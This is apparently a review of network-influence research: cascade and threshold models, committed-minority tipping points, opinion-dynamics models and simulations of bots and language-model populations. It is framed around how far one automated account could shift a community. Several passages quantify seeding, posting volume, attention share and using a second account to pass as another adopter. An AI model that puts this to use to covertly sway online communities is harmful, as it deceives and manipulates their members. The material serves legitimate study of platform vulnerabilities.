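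*Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) makes the strongest theoretical case against careful placement. It shows that, for the independent cascade model on a broad range of random networks, either choosing all the seeds at random and adding a few extra does better than the best possible choice of seeds, or even the cascade from the best possible choice doesn't spread far.

A draft paper, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), analyses networks in which every pair of people is equally likely to be linked. It compares random seeds with those of an imaginary planner who knows in advance which conversations will succeed, and who therefore does at least as well as any real planner. If R, the average number of people each informed person passes the news to, is above 1, most successful conversations join up into one large cluster. Any seed in the cluster reaches all of it, so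 a second seed there adds little. At R = 1.5, one random seed has a 58% chance of being in the cluster, and the chance that at least one of seven is in it is 99.8%. In simulations with 1,000 people at this rate, seven random seeds came within about 5% of the reach of the planner's best five. If R is 1 or less, there is no such cluster, and even the planner reaches a share of the network that shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

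Hubs can weaken the case for careful placement. Akbarpour and colleagues describe a network in which one person at the centre is linked to everybody else, there are no other links, and each link passes information on half the time. Seeding the centre informs about half the network. A single random seed is almost never the centre but informs it half the time, so it reaches about a quarter of the network on average. With five random seeds, the chance that at least one informs the centre is 97%, so the result is almost as good as seeding the centre directly. Random seeds can easily reach a hub because it has so many neighbours. In the researchers' simulation on a piece of Facebook's network, with nearly 4,000 members and a 5% chance per link, ten random seeds did better than eleven chosen by a standard measure of centrality.

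Random seeding does worse when speed matters. In simulations on the networks of Indian villages, it needed up to 15 extra seeds to match central seeding when the spread had only one or two rounds, and fewer than nine extra when it had three or more.

The main evidence that placement matters comes from field trials in villages. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, mapped social networks in 200 villages in Malawi and varied which farmers first learned a new farming technique. Choosing central farmers helped the technique spread. They suggest this is because many farmers need to learn from several people before they adopt. Farmers chosen at random seldom share a neighbour, so few others hear about the technique from two of them. Akbarpour and colleagues accept that their result can fail under these conditions. They also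 point out, from an earlier version of the Malawi study, that the technique spread very little beyond the first farmers under any method, and they too would expect placement to help when spread is that limited.

Trials elsewhere are less clear. In India, Banerjee and colleagues found in 2013 that more people joined a microfinance scheme in villages where the first people to hear of it were central in the wider network. The number of direct links those first people had made no such difference. When Akbarpour and colleagues ran the spreading model from that study, eleven random seeds did nearly as well as ten central ones. They got a similar result with six random seeds against five central ones for a study of weather insurance among Chinese rice farmers. Both comparisons are simulations, not field trials. In Honduras, Kim and colleagues gave the first chance to promote multivitamins and chlorine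 for drinking water to the most frequently named villagers or to villagers chosen in other ways. Starting with the most frequently named people was not reliably better than starting with random ones.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they ask different questions. Akbarpour and colleagues ask whether choosing well-placed seeds is worth the cost when one could add a few more seeds instead. Mapping a network can be expensive, and they cite an estimate of $190,000 and more than eight months for 120 Indian villages. Beaman and colleagues ask whether it matters which farmers go first. Central seeds can do better than the same number of random ones and still be worse value than slightly more random ones.

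### One automated account as a single seed

An operator with only one account can't add a few more seeds, so placement could matter more to them than to a marketer. In the random network described above, an operator who could always pick a seed that takes off would do better than random choice by a factor of 1/q, which is 1.25 at R = 2, 1.7 at R = 1.5 and 5.7 at R = 1.1. Good placement therefore helps most when the idea can barely spread, and a random position is nearly as good when the idea is more contagious.

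When R is below 1, as it seems to be for the average post on Twitter, the account's own audience largely determines the result. The account in the earlier example gives each of 1,000 members a 1% chance of taking up a habit. It directly leads ten people to take it up on average, and the branching estimate gives the total.

| R among members | Total adopters, not counting the account |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.5 |
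| 0.23 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |

At the rates Goel and colleagues' data imply for people who repost, the members' own sharing adds less than one person to the original ten. To win 100 people, the account would need to get the attention of nearly ten times as many members, or promote something that members share far more readily than a typical link. If nobody sees the account, D and the total are both zero, whatever the value of R.

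An account that contacts members widely also has an advantage over a single seed, because the ten people it wins over are scattered across the community, much like ten random seeds. If the habit has an R of 1.1, one random seed has an 18% chance of starting a large cascade, and ten have a chance of about 86%, without anyone having to choose them well. A few extra random seeds help so much in Akbarpour and colleagues' work for the same reason. An account with a broad, weak effect could therefore match a well-placed one, provided that the habit can spread by itself.

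Automation also lets an agent try many times. At the rate of large cascades that Goel and colleagues measured, an account posting ten links a day would wait about 400 days on average for one that reached 100 people. That assumes the account does as well as the average poster in their data, and one with few followers would probably wait much longer. The operator also couldn't predict which link would succeed, so a rare success would give the account little control over what the community passes on.

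## When people need to see several others first

The independent cascade model describes simple contagion, in which a single contact can be enough to win somebody over. This is why ten converts scattered across a community can reach so many people. In a complex contagion, a person needs to see several others adopt before adopting. For example, a messaging app is of little use until several friends have it, and a worker who strikes alone may lose the job. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani, 2024) gives effort, cost and risk to one's reputation as reasons why people wait for others.

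### One agent in a crowd

In Granovetter's crowd, thresholds run from 0 to 99, so nearly everyone waits for several others to riot first. All 100 people end up rioting, but if the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one does. Suppose an AI agent that acts regardless of what others do joins this second crowd, and everyone counts it as a rioter. There are now two rioters at the start, so both people with a threshold of 2 join in. That makes four, which brings in the people with thresholds of 3 and 4, and so on until all 100 people are rioting, 99 more than without the agent.

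| Thresholds in the crowd | People rioting with no agent | With one agent | With two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, … 99 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, 3, 3, 3, 4, … 99 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The same agent adds nobody to the first crowd, because everyone there would have rioted anyway. It also adds nobody to the third, because two rioters are still one too few to draw in anyone else. Yet the average thresholds of the three crowds are nearly identical, at 49.50, 49.51 and 49.53. An operator who knew only how ready people were on average could not predict whether the agent would have a large effect or none.

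A group that is more willing to act on average can be less likely to do so. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) compare the 0-to-99 crowd with a group whose members are all keen to act but unwilling to go first. The keen group does nothing, while the crowd riots despite being far less willing on average. If everyone in the keen group is waiting for one other person to act, a single agent would set them all off.

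### Why a cluster can succeed where a lone seed fails

Granovetter's rioters can all see one another, but members of an online community mostly see the people they follow, so it also matters where the adopters are in the network.

If Dev adopts only after both of the people he reads have adopted, the second adopter adds more than the first. The linear threshold model still has diminishing returns because it averages over thresholds drawn at random. Fixed thresholds remove this averaging, and σ is no longer submodular.

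The effect can be very large across a whole network. In a ring of 1,000 members, suppose each member reads the two nearest members on either side and adopts once two of those four have adopted. A single seed activates nobody else. With two seeds side by side, the next member along reads two adopters and adopts, then so does the one after that, until all 1,000 have adopted. The first seed adds 1 adopter and the second adds 999. But if the two seeds are five or more places apart, no member reads both, and the total stays at 2.

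Choosing seeds at random works well for simple contagion but poorly here. Ten random seeds have about a 31% chance of including two that are close enough together for the habit to spread. Otherwise it never gets past those ten people, although two well-placed seeds would have reached everybody. In an earlier draft of the Malawi farming study, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2020), who had followed the villages for three years, warn that without proper targeting the spread can stall and adoption can stay low indefinitely.

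Finding the right cluster can also be extremely hard. Kempe and colleagues proved this in 2003 by extending their Set Cover network, in which some accounts stand for sets and their followers stand for elements. They added many more members, each of whom adopts only when every element has adopted. For example, there might be 100 elements, a million added members and a budget of ten seeds. If some ten sets cover all the elements, seeding their accounts activates 1,000,110 members. If the seeds miss even one element, fewer than 110 members become active. A fast method that came anywhere near the best result could therefore be used to determine whether ten such sets exist, which is an NP-hard problem.

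Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a result within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best one, where n is the number of members and ε is any number above zero. A guarantee within a factor of n would be trivial, because any seed activates at least itself, and n^(1−ε) approaches n as ε shrinks. This limit applies to worst-case networks. On the ring, by contrast, a planner who knows the thresholds only has to put two seeds next to each other.

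A lone agent doesn't have that option, but it may make it easier for a human member to start the spread. Suppose the agent has taken up the habit and a list of recent visitors shows the agent to all 1,000 members of the ring. Each member now sees one of the two adopters they need, so nobody acts. If one human member then adopts the habit for some other reason, that person's neighbours see two adopters, and the habit spreads around the whole ring. With the agent visible, each member needs to see only one other adopter. A second account run by the same operator would start the spread, as long as members counted the two accounts as separate adopters.

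All of this assumes that members count the agent among the others they are waiting for, but they may not count a stranger or a machine. It also assumes that they wait for a fixed number of people. If someone reads 100 accounts and waits for 20% of them to act, any one account provides only a twentieth of the influence needed.

### How strict real thresholds are

The best evidence on whether two adopters have more than twice the effect of one comes from a mobile phone network with 48 million users. Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, analysed a marketing campaign that encouraged randomly chosen customers to share a coupon for mobile data. Chance determined whether someone had one or two friends among those customers, so the researchers could separate the friends' influence from the tendency of similar people to be friends and like the same products.

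Within seven days, one adopting friend raised a person's chance of redeeming a coupon by 1.0 percentage point, and two raised it by 6.0 points. The independent cascade model, which treats each friend's influence as a separate attempt, predicts an increase of only about 2.0 points for two friends (1 − 0.99²). The estimate for two friends is much less precise (roughly ±2.4 points), but even its lower end is well above 2. Within the first six hours, two friends also had about 2.6 times the effect that separate attempts would give.

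Mossel and Roch's theorem guarantees diminishing returns for the network if every individual shows them. Here the first friend added one point and the second added five, so for this product at least, a planner couldn't rely on the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee, and two agents could achieve more than twice as much as one.

But a single friend did have some effect, so these thresholds are not strict, and that changes how the product spreads. Lee and colleagues' *Appendix for Complex Contagion in Social Networks* describes simulations in which each person has 20 contacts and each early adopter persuades 1.2 others on average. With mild reinforcement, where two adopters have somewhat more effect together than two separate attempts would, the growth curve looks just like that of a simple contagion. Growth visibly speeds up over time only when reinforcement is strong.

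This is because few people see two adopters while adopters are rare. If 0.1% of members have adopted and they are scattered at random, about 2% of people with 20 contacts see one adopter and only about 0.02% see two or more, so reinforcement affects almost nobody. Later, when a highly contagious product has reached many people, most of them would have adopted without reinforcement. A smooth growth curve is therefore not evidence that people act on single contacts. A lone seed may still succeed even if individuals respond to reinforcement.

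The resemblance to simple contagion is limited, though. The simulated spread sped up when reinforcement was set at 2, and the campaign produced estimates between 2.3 and 3.1. Adopters who cluster together, as friends tend to, also give other people a second exposure much sooner than scattered adopters do.

How strictly people keep to their thresholds also affects which network shapes help a behaviour spread. On the ring, if everyone needs two adopters, a link to somebody on the far side is useless because it provides only one. Analyses with strict thresholds have therefore found that complex contagions spread best through tightly clustered networks. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges that conclusion. If people occasionally adopt below their threshold, a distant link can sometimes create an adopter in a new part of the network, from which a second cluster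 grows. An account that contacts everyone resembles a very large number of such links. If it wins over ten scattered members who act on a single contact, and everyone else on the ring waits for two human adopters, it has the same 31% chance of success as ten random seeds.

In the coupon campaign, friends had more influence on people with whom they shared other friends. A stranger's account with no ties in the community would probably lack this advantage, but it might gain from posting publicly. A few customers posted their coupon codes in an online community where strangers could find them, and other people redeemed those four codes 10 to 50 times as often as a typical, privately shared code. The researchers excluded the four codes from their analysis because they were studying influence between friends.

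### Measured thresholds in people and language models

Thresholds are hard to infer from past behaviour. If someone adopted after five friends had, two might have been enough, and the other three might have adopted before she acted. If she never adopted, we can't tell whether ten would have persuaded her. Tanase and colleagues instead estimated thresholds from choices between hypothetical options. About 300 people chose between messaging apps, described by features such as video calls and by the percentage of friends already using each one. Another group of about 300 chose between energy policies, described by features such as cost and by the percentage of their peers in support.

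From each person's choices, the researchers estimated how much she valued the features and how much weight she gave to other people. Her threshold is then

threshold = resistance / weight of the social signal.

A person's resistance is how much more she values her present option than a new one when nobody else has chosen the new one. Suppose Chloe values her present app at 5 and a new one at 2, and would value the new one by 10 more if all her friends used it. Her resistance is 3, so she switches once 3/10, or 30%, of her friends have. Somebody with no resistance adopts without waiting for anyone. If a person's resistance is greater than the value that all her friends adopting would add, she never adopts. The estimated thresholds predicted held-out choices better than random thresholds did.

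For the apps, 61% of the combinations of person and product fell between these extremes, where the number of other adopters could change the decision, compared with only 20% for the energy policies. Most people supported or opposed a policy whatever their peers thought. The choices were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a crowd of adopters, real or artificial, could influence which app people use far more than which policy they support.

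Hitz, Feng and colleagues gave language models the same kinds of choice in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025; final version in *npj Complexity*, 6 November 2026). The final version compares five models with 277 people for the policies and 284 for the apps, according to the Russian newspaper Век in *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026). The models generally had lower thresholds than the people, meaning they needed to see fewer others choose an option before choosing it themselves.

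The researchers then used the results in 155,520 simulations on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing a growing share of the members with artificial ones. Век reports that final adoption rose with the share of artificial members, and that even a fairly small share could raise it above the level in a purely human network. Artificial members would probably make less difference to policies than to apps, because fewer people's choices of policy depend on what others choose.

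The artificial members in these simulations are easily influenced, so they amplify what others have started rather than steer anyone towards a goal of their own. Suppose Eva will adopt an app once two of her contacts have. One already has, and another is a cautious person who would need to see three adopters. If a language model that needs to see only one takes the cautious person's place, it adopts the app, and Eva now sees two adopters, so she adopts too. The model has made no argument for the app and would have spread a rival one just as readily, so whoever chooses the seeds decides what spreads. Hitz and colleagues had the models answer structured questions and used a computer to calculate the spread; they did not release any agents into a live community.

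Members who are easily influenced can also protect what is already popular. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* that groups of language models can reach agreement by following the majority. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes later preprints in which models conformed even to wrong answers. The simulations of apps and policies track the adoption of something new, so members who follow others can only help it spread. In a community where most people follow an old custom and members can switch back, the same agents would tend to side with the custom.

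### How large a committed minority has to be

To overturn an established custom, an agent must instead never give way. A committed minority is a group that never gives up its position. Several lines of research address how large such a group must be to convert everyone else.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a version of the naming game, a model of how a group settles on a shared word or view. The committed minority holds view A and everyone else starts with B. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices a view to a randomly chosen listener. If the view is new to the listener, she adds it to the one she has. If she already holds it, both she and the speaker drop any other view. Committed members follow the same rules when they speak, but their own view never changes.

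Somebody who holds B therefore has to meet A twice in a row before switching to it completely. With 5% of the group committed to A and nearly everyone else holding B, a person who is wavering is about nineteen times as likely to return to B as to switch to A. As the committed minority grows, more people waver at any one time, and because they voice A half the time, they make still more people waver. When the minority reaches about 9.8% of the group, this process continues until B disappears. The share of the whole group holding only B drops abruptly from about 65% just below that threshold to zero just above it.

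In a finite group, a minority of any size eventually wins, because an unlikely run of conversations will at some point convert everyone else. Below the tipping point, the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, so each extra hundred members multiplies it by roughly the same factor. Above the tipping point, the wait grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so doubling the group adds a fixed amount of time. The tipping point is slightly lower in random networks where people have few contacts. Xie and colleagues say that the model suits views that people can change easily.

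An experiment with people found a higher figure. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues had groups settle on a convention, then brought in confederates who pushed for a different one. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms and conventions* (2024), 194 people in ten groups, about 20 per group, were asked to agree on a name for a face. Anyone in a group could meet anyone else, and participants earned money by agreeing. The review describes the confederates as computer bots and reports that they made up 15% to 35% of each group.

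Committed minorities below 25% failed to change the name their group used, and those of 25% or more succeeded. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* reports that groups with 17%, 19% and 21% committed members kept the old name, while one with 25% switched rapidly. In a group of about 20, the difference between 21% and 25% is roughly one person. The experiment spread ten groups over a range of shares, so it is good evidence that a tipping point exists but weaker evidence that it is exactly 25%. It also measured behaviour rather than opinion, since participants could use the new name just to get paid while still preferring the old one.

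Other versions of the naming game give widely varying estimates of the committed share needed to win over a group. In *The Emergence of Consensus*, a 2017 primer on models of agreement, it runs from 10% to 40% when people differ in how firmly they hold their views. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) covers groups that start with many competing views instead of one. The more views there are among the uncommitted, the smaller the committed minority needs to be, and in extreme cases a fixed number of committed members is enough, however large the population is.

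| Setting | Committed members needed |
|---|---|
| Two views, all uncommitted members equally easy to shift (Xie and colleagues) | About 10% |
| Naming game with varying commitment (*The Emergence of Consensus*) | 10% to 40% |
| Paid groups of people agreeing on a name (Centola and colleagues) | About 25% |
| Very many competing views (*Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities*) | A fixed number, whatever the population |

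These figures differ largely because the opposition differs. Members of Xie and colleagues' simulated group keep no record of how often each view has come up, so two encounters can change a member's view however long they have held it. Paid participants who remember many rounds in which the old name worked have good reason to hold out longer. Experiments also have to end, so a minority that would have won with more time counts as a failure. When uncommitted people are split between hundreds of views, each rival view is rare, so people who waver seldom hear their old view again in time to return to it.

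By these estimates, a single committed account is far too small a minority to overturn a settled custom in a large community. In a community of 1,000, it makes up 0.1% of members, and even the 10% model requires a hundred times that share. It could matter in a chat group of ten, or in a new community that has not yet settled on a custom.

These percentages are shares of members, however, and the models assume that everyone speaks about equally often. An account among 1,000 members that posted a hundred times as often as anyone else would produce about 9% of all posts. In the naming game, hearing a view twice from one account has the same effect as hearing it from two people, so that account would come close to the tipping point. If people need to see several different adopters first, the account counts as only one, however often it posts.

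## Agents that never change their mind

Kempe and colleagues' rule that active members stay active suits a purchase, because somebody who regrets buying a phone has still bought it. It suits an opinion less well, since people can give one up and later return to it. In *A Note on Maximizing the Spread of Influence in Social Networks*, Even-Dar and Shapira argue that permanent activation fits infections, but that even a model of which product somebody currently uses should let people switch back.

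A seed is also a poor description of an automated account, because a seed in a cascade has only one chance with each follower, while an automated account can repeat its message every day for years. Its readers' replies won't change its position unless its operator allows that. In opinion models, a participant that influences others but never changes its own opinion is called a stubborn agent. The committed members in the naming game were stubborn too, but they could quickly convert a large group only above a tipping point. Models in which people copy or average one another's opinions have no tipping point, so they are better for working out what one stubborn agent can do.

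### Copying one person at a time

In the voter model, every member holds one of two opinions, 0 or 1, and links run in both directions. At each step, each member picks one neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's current opinion. Members count as their own neighbours, so they sometimes pick themselves and keep their opinion.

We can trace Ben's opinion back to its source. He copied it from somebody at the last step, who had copied it from somebody at the step before, and so on. This trail is a random walk through the network, so the chance that Ben now holds the opinion Ana started with is the chance that a random walk from Ben ends at Ana after the same number of steps.

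A long enough walk ends at each member with a probability proportional to that member's number of links, wherever it began. If the planner gives opinion 1 to a set of seeds and everyone else starts with 0, the expected share of members who hold 1 in the long run is

(links of all the seeds) / (links of all members, added up).

Even-Dar and Shapira conclude that, when every seed costs the same, the best seeds for the long run are the members with the most links. Choosing seeds this way failed in the independent cascade model because two hubs with the same followers wasted effort on each other's converts. In the voter model, a follower holds one opinion at a time, copied from one person, so a second hub doubles the chance that the opinion came from a hub. The seeds' contributions therefore add up even when their followers overlap. For a shorter campaign, the planner can quickly find the exact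 best seeds by calculating each member's contribution from the same random walks and picking the members with the largest.

But a seed has little influence in this model. Even-Dar and Shapira show that the community almost certainly reaches complete agreement eventually, so the share of members a seed can expect to win is also its chance of winning everybody. In a community of 1,000 members with equal numbers of links, that chance is 0.1% for one seed, and otherwise its opinion dies out. A seed with ten times as many links as the others has a chance of about 1%.

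A stubborn agent does far better. A backward walk stops when it reaches the agent, because the agent copied its opinion from nobody. If there is only one stubborn agent and everyone can trace a path to it, every walk eventually reaches it and the whole community adopts its opinion. This may take a long time. In a community of 1,000 members who are all linked to one another and to the agent, a member copies the agent directly about once in 1,000 steps.

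Now suppose that some stubborn agents hold 1, others hold 0, and everybody is linked to everybody else. Each walk ends at the first stubborn agent it meets, which is equally likely to be any of them. The expected share of ordinary members who hold 1 is therefore

(stubborn agents holding 1) / (all stubborn agents).

The size of the community doesn't appear in this formula. If one automated account faces one equally stubborn human, its expected share is half the members, whether there are ten or ten thousand. If it faces 99 such humans, its expected share is 1%. On any subject that people care about, a large community probably contains many members who won't change their minds, so a lone account's expected share is small.

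These are averages over time, and the split can swing widely around them. With one stubborn agent on each side and members revising their opinions one at a time, every split is equally common in the long run, from no members holding opinion 1 to all of them holding it. With a hundred stubborn agents on each side, the split stays close to half.

### Averaging, and an absurd result

People can also move part of the way towards a view. The DeGroot model represents each opinion as a number on a scale, such as from 0 for complete opposition to 1 for complete support. In each round, members replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they read, usually including their own. The weights add up to 1, and each is the share of attention a member gives to that opinion. If Ben is at 0.2 and gives equal weight to his own opinion and Ana's, which is at 0.8, he moves to 0.5.

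Let everyone start at 0 except for one stubborn agent at 1, which has the same attention share w with every member. Each round closes a fraction w of the remaining gap, so after t rounds everyone is at

1 − (1 − w)ᵗ.

With an attention share of 1%, members' opinions reach 0.5 after 69 rounds and 0.99 after 459. With a share of 0.1%, they take about ten times as long to reach the same final value. The agent only needs to directly reach one member whose opinion reaches everyone else through some chain of readers.

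If the model were right, any account that insisted for long enough that the Earth is flat would persuade every astronomer on the site. The model fails because its members retain none of the reasons for their original opinions. Each round replaces part of a member's original opinion with other people's, and only the stubborn agent keeps contributing the opinion it started with.

### What a given share of attention achieves

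The Friedkin-Johnsen model repairs this by letting members hold on to their first opinion. In each round, a member's new opinion is

a × (first opinion) + (1 − a) × (weighted average of the opinions the member reads).

The number a measures how firmly people hold to their initial opinions. At a = 0 this is the DeGroot model, and at a = 1 nobody changes their opinion.

Suppose again that everyone starts at 0, the agent always holds 1, and w is the agent's attention share in the part of the update that comes from reading. Once opinions settle, all members are at the same value x, which the next round must leave unchanged:

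x = a × 0 + (1 − a) × (w × 1 + (1 − w) × x).

Moving the terms with x to one side gives

x = (1 − a)w / (a + (1 − a)w).

If people keep a weight of 0.2 on their first opinion, an agent that gets 1% of their attention moves their opinions to about 0.04, and one that gets 10% moves them to about 0.29.

| Agent's attention share | a = 0.05 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
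| 1% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If everyone starts somewhere other than 0, the same numbers give the fraction of the gap to the agent's opinion that closes.

Most of the shift comes from members influencing one another. At a = 0.2 and w = 1%, the agent's direct pull in one round is 0.008. The final shift is nearly five times as large, because members who have moved slightly also pull the others. The formula for the final shift has the same form as the branching estimate for cascades, D / (1 − R), where the direct effect D is now (1 − a)w and R is (1 − a)(1 − w).

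In the formula, the shift depends on the agent's share of attention, not on whether the agent is present. In a community of 1,000 where members give every account equal weight, one more account gets about 0.1% of attention and, at a = 0.2, shifts opinion by 0.004. The prolific account from the naming-game example wrote about 9% of all posts. If members weigh every post equally, that is also its attention share, and the shift is about 0.27. In practice, a site's rules for notices and ranking affect this share as much as the amount an account writes.

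Persistence matters less than in the DeGroot model. At a = 0.2 and w = 1%, about 90% of the eventual shift happens in the first ten rounds, and posting for another year adds almost nothing. If the agent stops posting, members drift back to their original opinions, with a fifth of the remaining shift disappearing each round, so the agent has to keep posting to maintain the shift.

All of this assumes that everyone is equally persuadable. In the survey by Tanase and colleagues, most choices about energy policy didn't depend on peers. Suppose that 80% of members never move from 0 and the other 20% have a = 0.2. An agent with 10% of everyone's attention moves the persuadable members to about 0.09 and the community's average to about 0.02. If every member had a = 0.2, the average would be about 0.29. The difference arises because the immovable members are stubborn agents too, and they pull the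 others back towards 0.

### Simulated bots

Opinion models usually assume that people say what they think. According to spiral of silence theory, people who believe they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer and silences more of them. In simulations of this process, bots making up only 2% to 4% of a highly polarised network could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on their position and on how densely the network was linked. So few bots can have a large effect because the two sides start out nearly level, much as one extra rioter can set off the crowd in Granovetter's model. The bots change which view people are willing to express, but the silenced members may still hold their original opinion.

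The Friedkin-Johnsen formula also assumes that attention shares stay fixed as opinions change. *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) drops this assumption. Its model builds on Axelrod's model of how culture spreads, where each person has a list of traits and is more likely to copy a trait from somebody similar. Members are linked to their nearest neighbours on a ring, and a bot sends out traits but never takes any on. The paper found that a bot with weak direct influence could spread its views more widely than one with strong direct influence.

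Suppose each person has five traits and Chloe starts out identical to her neighbours. If a strong bot gives her all five of its own traits, she has nothing in common with her neighbours and they stop copying her. If a weak bot changes only one, she still shares the other four with them, and a neighbour has an 80% chance of adopting the new trait when she tries to pass it on. By this reasoning, a bot that slightly influences people who still fit in with their neighbours may achieve more than one that wins over a few people completely.

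*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these bot simulations. The researchers started with a network of about 10,000 real Twitter accounts and added inauthentic ones that posted only low-quality messages. Simulated members either wrote something new or reshared a message from their feed, favouring messages that were appealing, recent and popular among the accounts they followed. The researchers compared the average quality of messages in members' feeds with the quality in a network without inauthentic accounts.

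Inauthentic accounts did the most damage by gaining followers. When each member had a 10% chance of following each inauthentic account, average quality fell to less than half. When the chance was 1%, boosting the exposure of their messages 64-fold reduced quality to just under 70%, and making every message irresistibly appealing reduced it to about 70%.

These percentages describe a group of inauthentic accounts, not a lone one. Truong and colleagues added about 500, one for every twenty real accounts, and members followed about 180 real accounts each. A member with a 10% chance of following each inauthentic account would therefore follow about 50 of them, or 22% of all the accounts they follow. At 1%, they would follow about five, or just under 3%.

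Truong and colleagues also found that inauthentic accounts did less harm when they sought widely followed members as followers than when they gained followers at random. Seeking widely followed members crowded the low-quality messages into the same few feeds, where they competed with one another, and most members saw little of them. Even-Dar and Shapira's preference for well-connected members applies to people who have already adopted the opinion, and their model has no feeds that can fill up. An outside account that still has to get into people's feeds may gain more from reaching many members than from reaching a few prominent ones. However, Truong and colleagues' simulation measures exposure, which doesn't show that anyone believes the messages.

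An account's effective attention share can also include people who never see it. In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian simulated bots that influenced opinion through a recommender system, the software that chooses what to show each user. Counting only the replies and reposts between people and a bot would miss this influence.

### Populations of language models

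In the simulations described so far, opinions are numbers or labels, and messages contain no text. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced the simulated people with language models that read and write posts. These models can respond to arguments, but they also have built-in leanings towards certain views.

In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 copies of a Llama model discuss four policies for ten rounds. In each round, every agent read the opinions and reasons of all the others and could move one step on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Most agents started between −1 and 1, but up to ten always stayed at 2. They also ran a Friedkin-Johnsen model for comparison, and measured the average shift among the agents that were free to move.

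| Fixed agents out of 50 | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action | Friedkin-Johnsen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 0.47 |

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that discussion in language gives a minority more influence than classical models suggest, but the size of the difference depends on the stubbornness, a, that they gave members of the classical model, which was 0.5. Ten fixed agents have about 20% of each member's attention. With a at 0.5, the attention-share formula gives a shift of 0.34, not far from the 0.47 in their simulation. With a at about 0.065, it would give 1.49, the same as the language models' shift on AI safety. The language models' first opinions may simply have had very little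 effect on their later ones, because their prompts included their previous opinion but not their original one.

On three of the four topics, opinion also moved by 0.66 or more with no fixed agents. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, explain this kind of drift as a pull towards a default opinion that depends on the language model and the topic. They simulated discussions among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and fitted several models of opinion change to the results. Including the default opinion reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

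A pull towards a default opinion can make an agent look far more influential than it is. Suppose members start at 0 and put a weight of 0.1 on their first opinion, 0.1 on a default opinion of 1, and 0.8 on what they read. Without any agent, they drift to 0.5. An agent that always holds opinion 1 and gets 1% of their attention brings them to 0.52. Anyone who compared only the opinions before and after would credit the agent with all 0.52, when it caused about 0.02.

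Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, compared every campaign with a run that had the same network and starting opinions but no campaign. Their communities had 30 agents, each with an invented age, job and writing style, and each agent read four others. One campaigner argued for a claim and another against it. Each could deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds, and eight quiet rounds followed. Opinions were on a scale from −1 to 1. In communities without campaigns, the drift ranged from −0.15 on the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism to +0.15 on the true claim that vaccination has reduced child deaths. When both campaigners were active, drift accounted for about two fifths of the change on the autism claim.

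The campaigners were also language models, and they didn't always argue the positions they were assigned. The one assigned to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism argued the opposite in 97% of its messages. The one assigned to dispute the benefits of vaccination supported them in 58% of its messages, and on average it moved the community 0.21 towards accepting the claim that vaccination is beneficial. On the three contested claims, such as whether economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions, campaigners on both sides mostly argued their assigned positions and moved opinion in opposite directions. An operator who assigns a position to a language model can't assume that it will keep arguing for that position, or argue for it at all.

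Nasim and Fay's results also differ from the Friedkin-Johnsen model in how long an effect lasts. They gave the agents' starting opinions a weight of 0.3. If this weight worked like *a* in the formula, only about 6% of a campaign's effect would remain after eight quiet rounds. The effect did not fade back towards zero in that time on any of the eight claims. This may be because the agents had rewritten their opinions using the campaigners' arguments and kept repeating those arguments to one another.

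Timing also had a different effect among the language models. In a numerical population with the same networks and deliveries, both sides did best by sending their messages late. Among the language models, the campaigner for the claim about growth and emissions gained 0.15 by sending early against a late opponent, but only 0.03 when both sent late. No pair of schedules was the best choice for both sides at once. Nasim and Fay ran most pairs only eight times, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

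### Persistence and the number of accounts

*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) examined whether being stubborn helps a manipulator. The study simulated communities of language models on networks taken from Reddit and Twitter, and turned two, four or six members into manipulators with extreme opinions. Some manipulators could never change their minds, while others could still be persuaded. Those that never changed their minds increased polarisation, the spread of opinions around the average, much more than the others, which often drifted back towards the rest of the community.

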